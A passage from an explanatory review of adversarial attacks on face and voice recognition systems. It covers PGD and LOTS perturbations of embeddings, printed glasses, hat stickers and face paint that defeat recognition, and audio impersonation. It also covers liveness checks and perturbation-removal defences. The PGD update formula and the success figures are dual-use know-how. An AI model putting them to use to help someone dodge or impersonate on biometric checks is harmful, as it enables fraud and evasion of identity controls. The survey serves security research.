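| Information-theoretic metric learning | 7.3% | 57.1% | 92.8% |
| Local Fisher discriminant analysis | 15.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Their robust method | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% |

LMNN was as accurate as plain Euclidean distance on unaltered digits but mislabelled nearly every digit at a change of 1.0. This result contradicts the old belief most directly, because LMNN was designed to keep a safe gap. On five of the six datasets, all four older learning methods were less robust than plain distance. The exception was Splice, where plain distance mislabelled 32% of the unaltered samples and so had little accuracy to lose.

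The robust method in the last row trains M to directly enlarge the safe distance in the input. It beat plain distance both with and without attacks, so a linear distance can be made more robust without losing accuracy. With 11 neighbours voting, the exact worst-case error rate could not be computed. For plain distance at a change of 1.0, attacks produced 10.4% errors and the certified upper bound was 36.0%, so the true worst case lies between the two.

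Yang and colleagues added a similar term to LMNN, penalising training samples that lie too close to the boundary in input space. The average safe distance rose from 0.153 to 0.223 on 2,000 test digits and from 0.110 to 0.125 on recordings of spoken letters. Accuracy on unaltered samples rose slightly in both cases. They tested the classifiers with random noise. In one run on the digits, the noise had an average length of 0.294, nearly twice the average safe distance under ordinary LMNN, and accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 88.4%. Random noise is a weak test, because noise of that length would have changed most of the labels if it had pointed toward the nearest boundary.

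Both groups left nonlinear distances, which every modern face network uses, to future work. Their exact formula requires flat boundaries in the input space, and a deep network's boundaries are curved.

### Is the rule weaker than an ordinary classifier?

With one anchor per person, the nearest-anchor rule is a linear classifier. For a query q and an anchor a, the squared distance is |q − a|² = |q|² − 2 a·q + |a|². The term |q|² is the same for every anchor, so the nearest anchor is the one with the highest value of 2 a·q − |a|². An ordinary classifier's last layer computes scores of the same kind, using learned weights in place of the anchors, so the nearest-anchor rule can't produce a more complex boundary than that layer can.

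Khan and colleagues froze one network and compared three final stages attached to it: a standard linear layer, a linear support vector machine (which seeks the widest gap between classes) and a nearest-prototype rule with one learned example per class. Without any penalty on stretching, the average L2 change needed to alter the label of a handwritten digit was 1.57 for the nearest-prototype rule and 0.91 for each of the other two. The nearest-prototype rule also did best against a simple one-step attack on all three image sets.

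The advantage is less clear on harder images. On Imagenette, a set of ordinary photos, switching the rule's label took an average change of 0.387. The figure for the linear layer was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another, so the difference could be chance. When the network had the stretching penalty, the support vector machine did better than the rule against a stronger, multi-step attack on the same photos. The attacks on the rule also used a different loss from the attacks on the other two, and each attack had a single random start, so some of the rule's apparent robustness may come from a less suitable attack. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that naming the nearest example is worse than a standard output layer.

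The nearest-anchor rule has a weakness even without a network. Lu Wang and colleagues found that plain distance on raw pixels failed on 52% of digits at an L2 change of 1.5, or about 0.05 per pixel on average. This is close to the 0.06 that defeated the small neural network in 2013, although the two experiments measured slightly different things. But the changes that defeat raw-pixel comparison tend to look like the other class, such as the faint stroke of a 7. With a deep network, a pattern that has no such resemblance can still move the output towards another anchor, so an attack on a face photo can go unnoticed. Most of the danger in a face system therefore seems to come from the network, which white-box attacks from 2015 onwards exploit directly.

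A face gallery has a further practical disadvantage, which Khan and colleagues did not test. Their prototypes came from training on thousands of images, but a gallery may hold one photo per person, and the boundary lies halfway between two people's photos even if those photos are poor. If bad lighting puts Anna's anchor at −10 degrees on the circle instead of 0, the boundary with Boris moves from 30 to 25 degrees, and the probe's distance from it falls from 0.174 to 0.087. The operator could restore the original distance by enrolling a better photo, without changing the network.

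## Attacks by someone who has the model, from 2015

By 2015 researchers knew several ways to fool an image classifier, and the main ones used its class scores. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the score of the correct class, then changes the pixels to lower that score. A face system has no class score for Anna or Boris, because its operator enrolled them after training, so it was reasonable to hope that these attacks would fail against it, or at least be harder.

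Anyone who has the network can compute how each pixel affects the distance to an anchor just as easily as how it affects a class score.

### Moving the embedding

Someone who wants to dodge recognition fixes a budget ε and looks for the altered photo whose embedding is as far as possible from the right anchor's. An impersonator looks for the one whose embedding is as close as possible to the chosen person's anchor. Both problems usually get the same treatment, projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the photo in small steps. For dodging, with a limit on the change to each colour value, one step is:

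xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + η · sign( ∇ₓ ‖f(xₜ) − f(a)‖² ) ]

Here xₜ is the photo after t steps, a is the right anchor and η is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ gives how fast the squared distance grows as each colour value rises, and "sign" keeps only whether to raise or lower that value. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original photo to that limit. To impersonate Boris, the attacker replaces a with Boris's anchor and the plus sign with a minus. If the anchor comes from the same photo file, the gradient is zero, so the attack starts from a slightly randomised copy.

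The attacker doesn't need the stored anchor itself, because another photo of Boris from the internet gives nearly the same direction.

Pushing a probe away from the right anchor can move it further than necessary to change its label. Suppose that on the circle used earlier, with Anna's anchor at 0 degrees and Boris's at 60, the probe is at −20 degrees. The step above moves it away from both anchors, and it has to travel 130 degrees before Boris's anchor becomes the nearer one. Moving it toward Boris's anchor would take only 50 degrees. A dodging attack that only pushes away can therefore fail where a better-aimed attack would succeed, so its success rate is a lower limit on the rate an attacker can achieve.

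### Copying another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, studied the targeted version on ordinary photos. They searched for an altered version of a source image whose internal representation was as close as possible to that of a guide image. An internal representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's layers outputs, such as an embedding. No colour value could differ from the source by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used a general-purpose optimiser, which is slower than PGD.

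The attack never used labels, but the networks were classifiers, so the researchers could check which label each altered image received. On 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the network never assigned the source's label and assigned the guide's in 95 cases. Other networks assigned the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. People could see little or no trace of the guide in the altered images.

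Sabour and colleagues also compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide, a measurement more relevant to the nearest-anchor rule. The two sets were identical in 71% to 91% of cases, depending on the network, and shared at least two members in 95% to 100%. A system that labelled images by their nearest stored neighbour would nearly always have given both images the same label.

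The researchers also tested whether the copied representations looked unnatural. They fitted a simple statistical model to the representations around each guide image, and separately compared the angles to neighbouring points. By both measures, the altered images looked like ordinary neighbours of the guide. An operator checking for strange embeddings would probably have caught few of these attacks.

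### The first comparison on faces

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, tested whether a face system that compares embeddings resists attack better than a face classifier. They used VGG Face for both, a network that Oxford researchers had trained to classify photos of 2,622 celebrities. For the versions that compared embeddings, they made an anchor for each person by averaging the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer over up to 50 photos. They set the distance threshold so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different people would count as a match.

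Layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and scales them so that the most influential colour value moves by one grey level and the others by less. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves every value by the same amount, including those that hardly matter. LOTS also rounds the image to whole grey levels before testing it, so the attacker can save the result as a normal file. It stops when the system accepts the image or after 500 steps.

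Rozsa and colleagues took one photo each of twelve celebrities, six from the network's training set and six from outside it, and tried to alter each photo so that it would be identified as each other person in the gallery. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the classifier. All six celebrities from outside the training set could be matched to all 2,622 targets in the distance-based systems. The changes that fooled the distance-based systems were also slightly less visible. The altered photos of Naomi Watts averaged 0.989 when the attack used cosine distance and 0.972 when it used the classifier's scores, on a scale where 1 means visually identical to the original.

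Rozsa and colleagues concluded that embedding systems are easier to attack than classifiers, the opposite of what had been hoped. But the two tests set different tasks. To fool the classifier, an image had to look more like the target than like any of the other 2,621 people. To fool the distance-based system, it only had to pass one threshold, which was loose compared with those in NIST's tests, where false match rates are 1 in 100,000 or lower. Rozsa and colleagues expected LOTS to work at stricter thresholds too, but did not know whether the changes would stay invisible. The experiment therefore shows that using embeddings gives no protection, but it is weaker evidence that embeddings make a system easier to attack.

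The few failures against the classifier mostly involved the same 41 to 45 targets for every attacker. Rozsa and colleagues suspected that the network already had trouble recognising these people. How visible the changes had to be also varied by attacker, perhaps because a distinctive face starts out farther from everybody else's. Hugh Laurie's photo needed some of the most visible changes, and Halle Berry's and Ewan McGregor's needed the least visible.

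LOTS is still in use. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers and face recognition networks, uses it to describe how to move a probe's embedding towards a chosen gallery image.

### A claim of robustness, and a stronger attack

Five years after LOTS, researchers still disagreed about whether learned distances were weak in general. VisualPhishNet, a 2020 system that recognises phishing pages by their resemblance to trusted websites, came with results suggesting that it held up well against perturbations. Another study from the same year disagreed. Panum and colleagues suspected that the favourable results came from a weak attack, and ran a stronger one on four collections of images:

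- birds: 11,788 photos of 200 species
- cars: 16,185 photos of 196 models
- products: 120,053 photos from 22,634 eBay listings
- web pages: 10,558 screenshots, with 717 of them held back for testing

The test images showed birds, cars and products, not faces. As in a face system, though, the test classes were new to the network. The network was a ResNet-50, a common design, with an output of 128 numbers. Each test image served in turn as the probe, with the others as anchors.

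The attack used five steps of PGD to push each probe's embedding away from the nearest image with the same label. Each step was two fifths of the perturbation budget, so five steps could cross the whole allowed range from a random start. The researchers used two budgets. One was the limit of 0.01 per colour value, or about 2.5 grey levels. The other limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 4, which allows a similar change per colour value when spread evenly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so each would change by 4/√150,528 ≈ 0.0103, or about 2.6 grey levels.

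These are the shares of probes that still got the right label from the nearest anchor, for networks trained with the triplet loss:

| Images | Unaltered | Euclidean length up to 4 | Each value up to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 59.3% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Products | 69.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | 81.9% | 34.6% | 20.8% |

Networks trained with contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images instead of triplets, did about as badly on the first three collections. They did somewhat better on web pages, where 35.7% of probes kept the right label at the 0.01 budget. Panum and colleagues thought something about the web pages explained the difference, but did not find out what.

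The attack with a Euclidean budget of 4 was weaker than it could have been. A change of at most 0.01 per value has a Euclidean length of at most 3.88, so every perturbation in the last column was also allowed in the middle one. The best possible attack with a budget of 4 would therefore reduce accuracy to at most about 4.0% on birds and 0.2% on products, the figures in the last column. The five-step attack that the researchers ran reduced it less, so it missed stronger perturbations.

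VisualPhishNet's accuracy on web pages fell from 64.0% to 42.8% under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Panum and colleagues found it less robust than its developers had reported, although it did better under attack than either of the ordinarily trained networks. Both groups had tried to make their networks robust through training. Panum and colleagues' method raised accuracy under attack to 53.6% on products.

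### Fifteen face models and two commercial services

Yang, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the largest early test on faces in *RobFR* (2020). They attacked 15 ordinarily trained face networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. The task was verification, mainly on the 6,000 photo pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of which show the same person.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the strongest known, needs class scores, so it had to be rewritten to use distances. The version for dodging minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a penalty on any distance below the match threshold. Once the distance passes the threshold, the penalty is zero and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation.

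For each pair they then searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded. The table gives the median of these budgets for some of the networks, in grey levels out of 255, for an iterative attack very similar to PGD. Networks marked "IR" share a layer design.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Dodging | Impersonation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
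| MobileNet | 99.4% | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| AM-IR | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |

For every one of the 15 networks, a change of less than two grey levels per colour value was enough in half of the cases. Nobody would see this on a screen. (An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so a saved image needs a change of at least 1.)

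Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging, but in these measurements it was easier on all of the 15 networks except FaceNet. Low thresholds are a likely reason, because they make impersonation easier and dodging harder. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each network its best accuracy on the test pairs, which for ArcFace meant accepting any pair with a cosine similarity above about 0.28.

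They also concluded that a network's design affects robustness more than its training loss does, and that larger networks resist better. The dodging results lean that way, but for impersonation the loss seems to matter more. Five losses on one design gave impersonation medians from 0.92 to 1.41, while eight designs with one loss gave 0.77 to 1.09. AM-IR and CosFace-IR share both the design and the formula of the loss, yet their dodging medians are 1.41 and 1.78, as far apart as any two in that group of five. Something else in the training or the threshold therefore matters about as much as the loss. It is safer to conclude, as they also did, that better accuracy on ordinary photos did not bring much robustness, and that the angular-margin losses that had made face recognition so accurate did not fix the weakness.

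Simple defences did little. Compressing the photo as a JPEG before recognition raised the median perturbation for dodging to 2.77 grey levels, and randomly resizing and padding it raised the median to 4.56. But against the rewritten Carlini-Wagner attack, the network with JPEG compression did no better than several undefended networks. Training on attacked photos worked much better, with medians above 10 grey levels, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered photos to about 91%.

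The two commercial services belonged to Microsoft and Tencent. Yang and colleagues had no access to either model, so they computed perturbations of up to 8 grey levels on four public networks and submitted the results. Microsoft's service failed in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service resisted better, but the researchers still didn't call it reliable. They had again chosen the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the test pairs, so a customer using a different threshold would have seen different rates. The figures don't describe what either company sells in 2026.

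### How much the attacker has to know

A budget of eight grey levels should be plenty if half of all attacks succeed below two, and Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *FACESEC* on five public face networks: VGG Face, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. They set each threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and attacked 100 photos with 40 steps of PGD. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, every dodging attempt succeeded on all five. On classifiers built from the same networks to recognise 100 people, the success rate was 94% to 100%, so the gap that Rozsa and colleagues had found remained but was small.

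Tong and colleagues then took away parts of the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who lacks the training photos or the network's design has to rely on transfer from a substitute. For impersonation on the classifier version of the largest ArcFace network, the success rates were:

- 14% with neither the training photos nor the design
- 16% with the training photos only
- 42% with the design only
- 96% with both

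For FaceNet, knowing the design alone was enough for a 100% success rate. A company that keeps its training data secret but builds on a published design is therefore withholding the information that is less useful to an attacker. Dodging depended less on such knowledge, and succeeded on 81% of photos for the largest ArcFace classifier even when the attacker knew neither the design nor the training data.

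Tong and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that would work on many faces, so that an attacker would not have to compute a new one for each photo. When 20 photos had to share a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels, dodging succeeded for 41% to 53% of photos on four of the five embedding networks, compared with 3% to 15% on the classifier versions of those four. On FaceNet, it succeeded for 2% with the embedding version and 21% with the classifier. They say that embedding systems are significantly more fragile to shared perturbations of all types, but FaceNet is an exception for this type.

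Larger changes to a small area worked too. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, adding patterned glasses, stickers or face masks to the photos in software made at least 98% of dodging attempts succeed on every embedding network. A single mask pattern shared by 20 faces still worked on 92% or more. An existing defence, which trains a classifier on photos with adversarial rectangles pasted over part of the face, didn't work as well against masks. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five classifiers trained this way.

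### Patches without a new search, 2026

The attacks described so far all run a new search for each photo or group of photos. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, instead trained a second network in advance to generate the patches. It takes a photo of the attacker and a photo of the target and produces a patch in a single pass. One term in its training loss pulls the patched photo's embedding towards the target's, and another pushes it away from the attacker's.

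Their most dramatic result was in re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. They measured mean average precision, which is 100% when all the correct images come first in the search results. On a standard set of 32,668 pedestrian images, the patch reduced it from 90% to 0.4%. A random patch of the same kind reduced it only to 75%, so covering part of the picture explains little of the drop. A patch a third as large was much less effective, reducing precision only to 60%. A version made to look like a natural picture reduced it to 5%.

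These images show whole pedestrians, so the result provides little evidence about faces. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the patches achieved impersonation in 27% of attempts against FaceNet. The average similarities help explain this much lower rate. The patches raised cosine similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but lowered similarity to the attacker's own face only from 0.75 to 0.69. Claudel and colleagues counted a success whenever similarity to the target passed a threshold, as verification does. In a search of a gallery that also contained the attacker, the nearest anchor would usually still have been the attacker's.

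The paper lists 4.7% for an earlier attack with a patterned hat and 9.1% for one with glasses, yet states elsewhere that its own method performs slightly worse than the best existing ones. Either way, 27% is far below what unrestricted pixel changes achieved on the same kind of network in 2021. A patch can change only one part of the image, and this one came from a generator that did not search for the best pattern for each photo.

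FaceNet is also a design from 2015. Most of the algorithms that lead NIST's tests in 2026 are proprietary, so outside researchers can't compute gradients through them. The success rates above for attackers with full knowledge of the model come from public networks.

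## Attacks that pass through a camera or a microphone, from 2016

A change of one or two grey levels is enough to mislead a network that receives an image file, but there was reason to expect that a camera would not capture so small a change. The experiments below instead used changes that anyone can see, such as patterned glasses, a sticker or face paint.

### Why the changes became visible

A perturbation can survive printing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that an ordinary image classifier could still misclassify the photographs. A face is harder to attack this way because skin can't be repainted pixel by pixel and a head isn't flat.

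In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition by editing every pixel of a face in an image file. All these attacks succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 grey levels. But when they printed a perturbation and scanned it, the colours were off by 22.9 grey levels on average, about 13 times as much. They concluded that whole-face changes were far from practical.

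The size of the error is only part of the explanation, since random errors mostly cancel out, as the 2013 experiments on digits showed. Cameras also poorly capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and any movement shifts the pattern relative to the face. Both effects damage the fine detail that a faint perturbation depends on.

An attacker can get round this by changing a small area strongly. Sharif and colleagues' glasses covered about 6.5% of the face image. If every pixel had the same influence on a linear score, a change confined to that area would need to average 1.7 / 0.065 ≈ 26 grey levels to match the effect of 1.7 grey levels everywhere. Glasses can differ from skin by far more than that, which leaves ample room for printing errors. People can see the pattern but may take it for an ugly design. Sharif and colleagues therefore aimed to make the attack inconspicuous rather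 than invisible, and pointed out that a wearer could plausibly blame any misidentification on chance.

Infrared light partly avoids this trade-off because many camera sensors record it but people can't see it. Sharif and colleagues describe earlier glasses with infrared lamps that stopped software from detecting a face, but did not consider the glasses themselves inconspicuous.

### Printed glasses, 2016

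To find a pattern that would still work through a camera, Sharif and colleagues searched for one that worked on many photos of the wearer at once, with the glasses in slightly different positions. They also favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce. Later researchers call the general method expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates the changes the camera may introduce and looks for a pattern that works on average across them.

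Three of the researchers tested the results by wearing them. The researchers had full access to two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers. Both networks were classifiers built on VGG Face, so they compared class scores rather than distances to anchors. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photos in each session.

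Dodging worked in 97% to 100% of photos in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the glasses failed in every photo. The wearer was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, so the researchers suspected that glasses of any kind made the network more likely to identify him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80%.

Impersonation was much less even. The last column counts only photos in which the target's score also reached a threshold.

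| Wearer | Target | People the network knew | Labelled as target | With threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

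The threshold completely stopped the two weak attacks but did not affect the two strongest. Six pairs of people are too few to estimate how often an impersonator would find a suitable target, but an attacker who can choose among several targets has an advantage over one who must impersonate a particular person. The front of each pair of glasses cost about $0.22 to print.

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), the same group trained a network to generate the frames and reported that they were more robust and less conspicuous than earlier designs.

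### A sticker on a hat, 2019

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) stuck a printed colour rectangle to the front of a hat and measured the cosine similarity between the wearer's photo and the wearer's anchor, which is the comparison that face systems use. They had full access to the network, a public version of ArcFace. Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, facing the camera in even light.

They gave no success rate because success depends on the threshold, and the thresholds they quote for ArcFace range from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false alarms the operator accepts. In most cases, the sticker lowered similarity to the wearer's own anchor by more than 0.5 compared with a photo in the plain hat. Only one of the ten people stayed above 0.2, so the other nine would have gone unrecognised even at the loosest threshold, 0.328. The sticker had less effect on the two children under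 10, whose photos in the plain hat already matched their anchors less well.

Komkov and Petiushko also compared each photo with 1,000 other people. The best match among them was almost always closer than the wearer's own anchor, although the attack was not designed to do this. Without a threshold, the nearest-anchor rule would therefore usually have given the wrong name.

Four of the ten people then wore the same stickers in 11 other conditions, eight with the head tilted or turned and three with different lighting. Similarity to the correct anchor rose, but the attack still worked. It worked best when the wearer leaned forward, because more of the sticker then faced the camera. Komkov and Petiushko warn that four people are too few for a firm conclusion. The stickers also lowered similarity on other public networks, but by less.

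Oddly, the patterns looked like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko guess that the search produced eyebrow shapes because eyebrows matter a great deal for recognising faces, and that they looked raised because the patterns could only go on the hat.

### Nineteen phones in China, 2021

Both experiments used networks that the researchers could inspect. In January 2021 RealAI, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University, produced a much broader result. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that the company used a photo of each phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, and a tester wore the printed pattern on a pair of glasses. Of 20 phones, 19 unlocked within 15 minutes, and only an iPhone 11 stayed locked. The 19 were Android models from China's five largest brands, from cheap ones to a flagship released the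 month before.

In the same article, on the technology news site CnTechPost, Kang reports that RealAI passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name. These would be the most serious results in this area if they hold generally, but Kang does not say how many testers or attempts there were, or what RealAI knew about the phones' software.

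It also doesn't mention a control test, such as glasses with an ordinary printed photo of the owner's eyes. A plain photo is enough to unlock some phones, so without such a test it is hard to tell how much the computed pattern contributed. The iPhone may have resisted because Apple's Face ID measures the depth of a face with infrared light, whereas many Android phones use only the selfie camera. The demonstration is good evidence that those 19 phones had weak face checks, but weaker evidence that the perturbations unlocked them.

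### Face paint and projected light, 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests on real faces. They looked for a single painted pattern that would help anyone avoid recognition without needing a computer or a design of their own. Three painters applied stripes or chevrons to 20 volunteers of varied ancestry, taking 5 to 10 minutes each time. The researchers took 1,120 photos in good lighting, in five poses and at two distances, and tested ten public networks.

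The researchers computed the strongest pattern, a set of chevrons, on a network called TransFace, so the results on the other nine networks depended on how well the pattern transferred to them. The table gives each network's accuracy at recognising two photos as the same person.

| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 photos) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
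| FaceNet (CASIA photos) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 (SFace synthetic faces) | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face synthetic faces) | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50 (real photos) | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
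| Average | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The random pattern, which serves as a control, lowered average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for the computed one, so the computation clearly helped. But most of the average drop comes from a few networks, and the paint would nearly always have failed to fool a camera running IResNet18.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, with vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another. On real faces, two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, resisted attack better than all three transformers (TransFace, SwinFace and EdgeFace). Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since IResNet50 did far worse than both IResNet18 and IResNet100, which were trained on the same photos. The paper concludes that transformers resist attack much better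 than convolutional networks, but its simulations support this better than its photos do.

The simulations also greatly exaggerated the effect. Average accuracy fell to 26% when the researchers used an image generator to add the chevrons to photos, compared with 80% for real paint. One reason for the difference is that the photos were so clear and consistent that similarity could fall a long way before it crossed the threshold. Even so, Face ID failed to unlock several volunteers' own phones while they wore the paint. A strict threshold makes any dodging attack easier, including this one, but dodging doesn't help a thief unlock someone else's phone.

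Other physical attacks need more equipment. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe ProjAttacker (2025), which projects a computed mask of light onto the attacker's face. The attacker doesn't have to print or wear anything, but needs a projector and controlled lighting. An earlier method, AT3D, uses a 3D-printed textured mask fitted to the face, and can get past both recognition and some checks for fake faces. ImU, an attack that uses lipstick, requires a new computation for each user from photos of the impersonator and the target. These requirements are less of an obstacle when unlocking a stolen phone at home than when walking through a station.

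### Voices over the air

Voice systems that compare embeddings have the same weakness as face systems, but the perturbation is a faint added sound. Researchers have attacked both older systems, which use i-vectors (embeddings from a statistical model of sound), and newer ones, which use neural networks.

FakeBob (2019), one of the best-known attacks, impersonates a speaker using only the scores that the target system returns. It uses those scores to estimate how to change the audio, instead of computing this from the model. Its creators, Guangke Chen and colleagues, also cite attacks on open-source and commercial voice systems that still worked after the sound had travelled through the air.

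Playing an audio perturbation through the air distorts it, roughly as printing and photographing distort a visual pattern. In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) list echoes, background noise and the equipment itself as sources of this distortion. They simulated all three while computing the perturbation, which made it much more robust. Most of their tests also simulated the playback through the air. They also studied aims other than impersonation, such as making a system reject its rightful user.

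Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the attack in a real room against checks like those in a banking app. Such apps ask the customer to read random text, then check that the voice matches, the words are right and the sound is not a recording. A prepared recording of the customer would normally contain the wrong words. In the test, the attacker read the text aloud while a nearby laptop played one repeating sound, computed in advance to work with any words.

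Three volunteers, two men and a woman, took part in a meeting room, 1.7 metres from the microphone. The researchers had full access to the network that compared voices but not to the other two checks. They had measured the room's echoes, which a criminal may not be able to do. When each man impersonated the other, every attempt passed the voice comparison. Ordinary noise with the same peak level never passed. The computed sound hardly disturbed the check on the words, as speech recognition got 15.0% of words wrong, up from 11.4%.

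The check for recordings was a bigger obstacle. It accepted 67.7% of 120 attack recordings in which a person spoke live, compared with 37.7% of 45 examples from earlier attacks, including FakeBob, in which a loudspeaker played the whole altered voice. Even an attacker who always passed the voice comparison would therefore have failed about a third of the time. The researchers also used a fairly loose threshold. They set it at the equal error rate, where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects customers, which was 1.36% on their test recordings. A bank would probably choose a threshold that accepts fewer strangers.

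### Removing a perturbation from a voice

If the defender could subtract the added sound, the attack would fail and the original voice would be intact. Liping Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how far this is possible. They altered recordings so that the embedding moved away from the speaker's own, then tried various treatments and measured the equal error rate again. These are the results for 20 male speakers, for perturbations computed with full access to the network:

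| Recording | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.2% |
| Altered, no treatment | 56.7% |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 56.6% |
| Median smoothing | 38.7% |
| Better denoiser trained on altered recordings | 30.7% |
| AAC audio compression | 21.6% |
| Rounding of the waveform | 18.5% |
| Resynthesis by a generative network | 13.7% |
| Extra random noise | 13.0% |

An equal error rate above 50% is worse than guessing. It means the altered recordings tended to match strangers better than the right speaker. The ordinary denoiser had no effect, presumably because the perturbation doesn't resemble the background noise the researchers trained it on. Adding noise restored identity better than trying to remove the perturbation, but it also made the recording sound worse, and an error rate of 13% would still be too high for a bank.

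These attackers also did not adapt to the treatment. Most of the 22 treatments that Guangke Chen and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Removal worked much better on perturbations from a trained generator, a network that produces them in one pass. A denoiser trained on the generator's output cut the equal error rate from 18.6% to about 1.3%. The researchers could restore the waveform almost completely only when they trained the generator and the denoiser together. An attacker would not cooperate in that training, but it could suit people who disguise their voices for privacy and want a trusted listener to be able to undo the disguise.

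### What liveness checks catch

Most products also run a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the sensor. Liveness checking is part of presentation attack detection, which targets printed photos, videos on a screen and masks.

Checking for blinks and lip movements catches a paper photo but not a replayed video, according to *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, a 2019 paper by Tencent researchers. Software can also analyse how points in the picture move, since a flat photo and a solid head move differently. Attention detection checks that the person's eyes are open and directed at the phone, to stop someone from unlocking it with a sleeping owner's face.

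Patterned glasses are hard for liveness checks to catch because a living person is wearing them, so the face has depth, blinks and responds to instructions. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues' attack passed the test for recordings more often when a live person was speaking. But some liveness checks also examine the texture of the image, and can detect a strange pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) acknowledges that anti-spoofing models stop a substantial number of perturbations aimed only at recognition, and presents an attack designed to defeat both models with one change. This is harder than defeating recognition alone, but possible.

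Under the main international standard for testing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, testers measure how often a system accepts each type of fake and how often it rejects genuine users. Android uses a similar figure, the spoof acceptance rate, and reserves its strongest class of biometric unlock for systems that accept at most 7% of fakes. IOActive (2025), a security company, uses this rate to compare phones that rely on a single selfie camera. The tester chooses which fakes to try, so a good result against photos and masks doesn't show how often computed patterns would succeed.

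A plain photo can still fool some face recognition products in 2026. OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026) summarises tests of 30 smart door locks by consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, in which a photo easily opened three of the locks that had face recognition. SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo* describes a segment about the tests by the state broadcaster CCTV. Aadeetya's *Face ID on these Android phones carry a major security risk* (April 2026) covers a report of the same weakness in Android phones. The locks show that a product can go on sale without an effective liveness check, in which case its resistance to perturbations hardly matters.

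### Injected video and limited attempts

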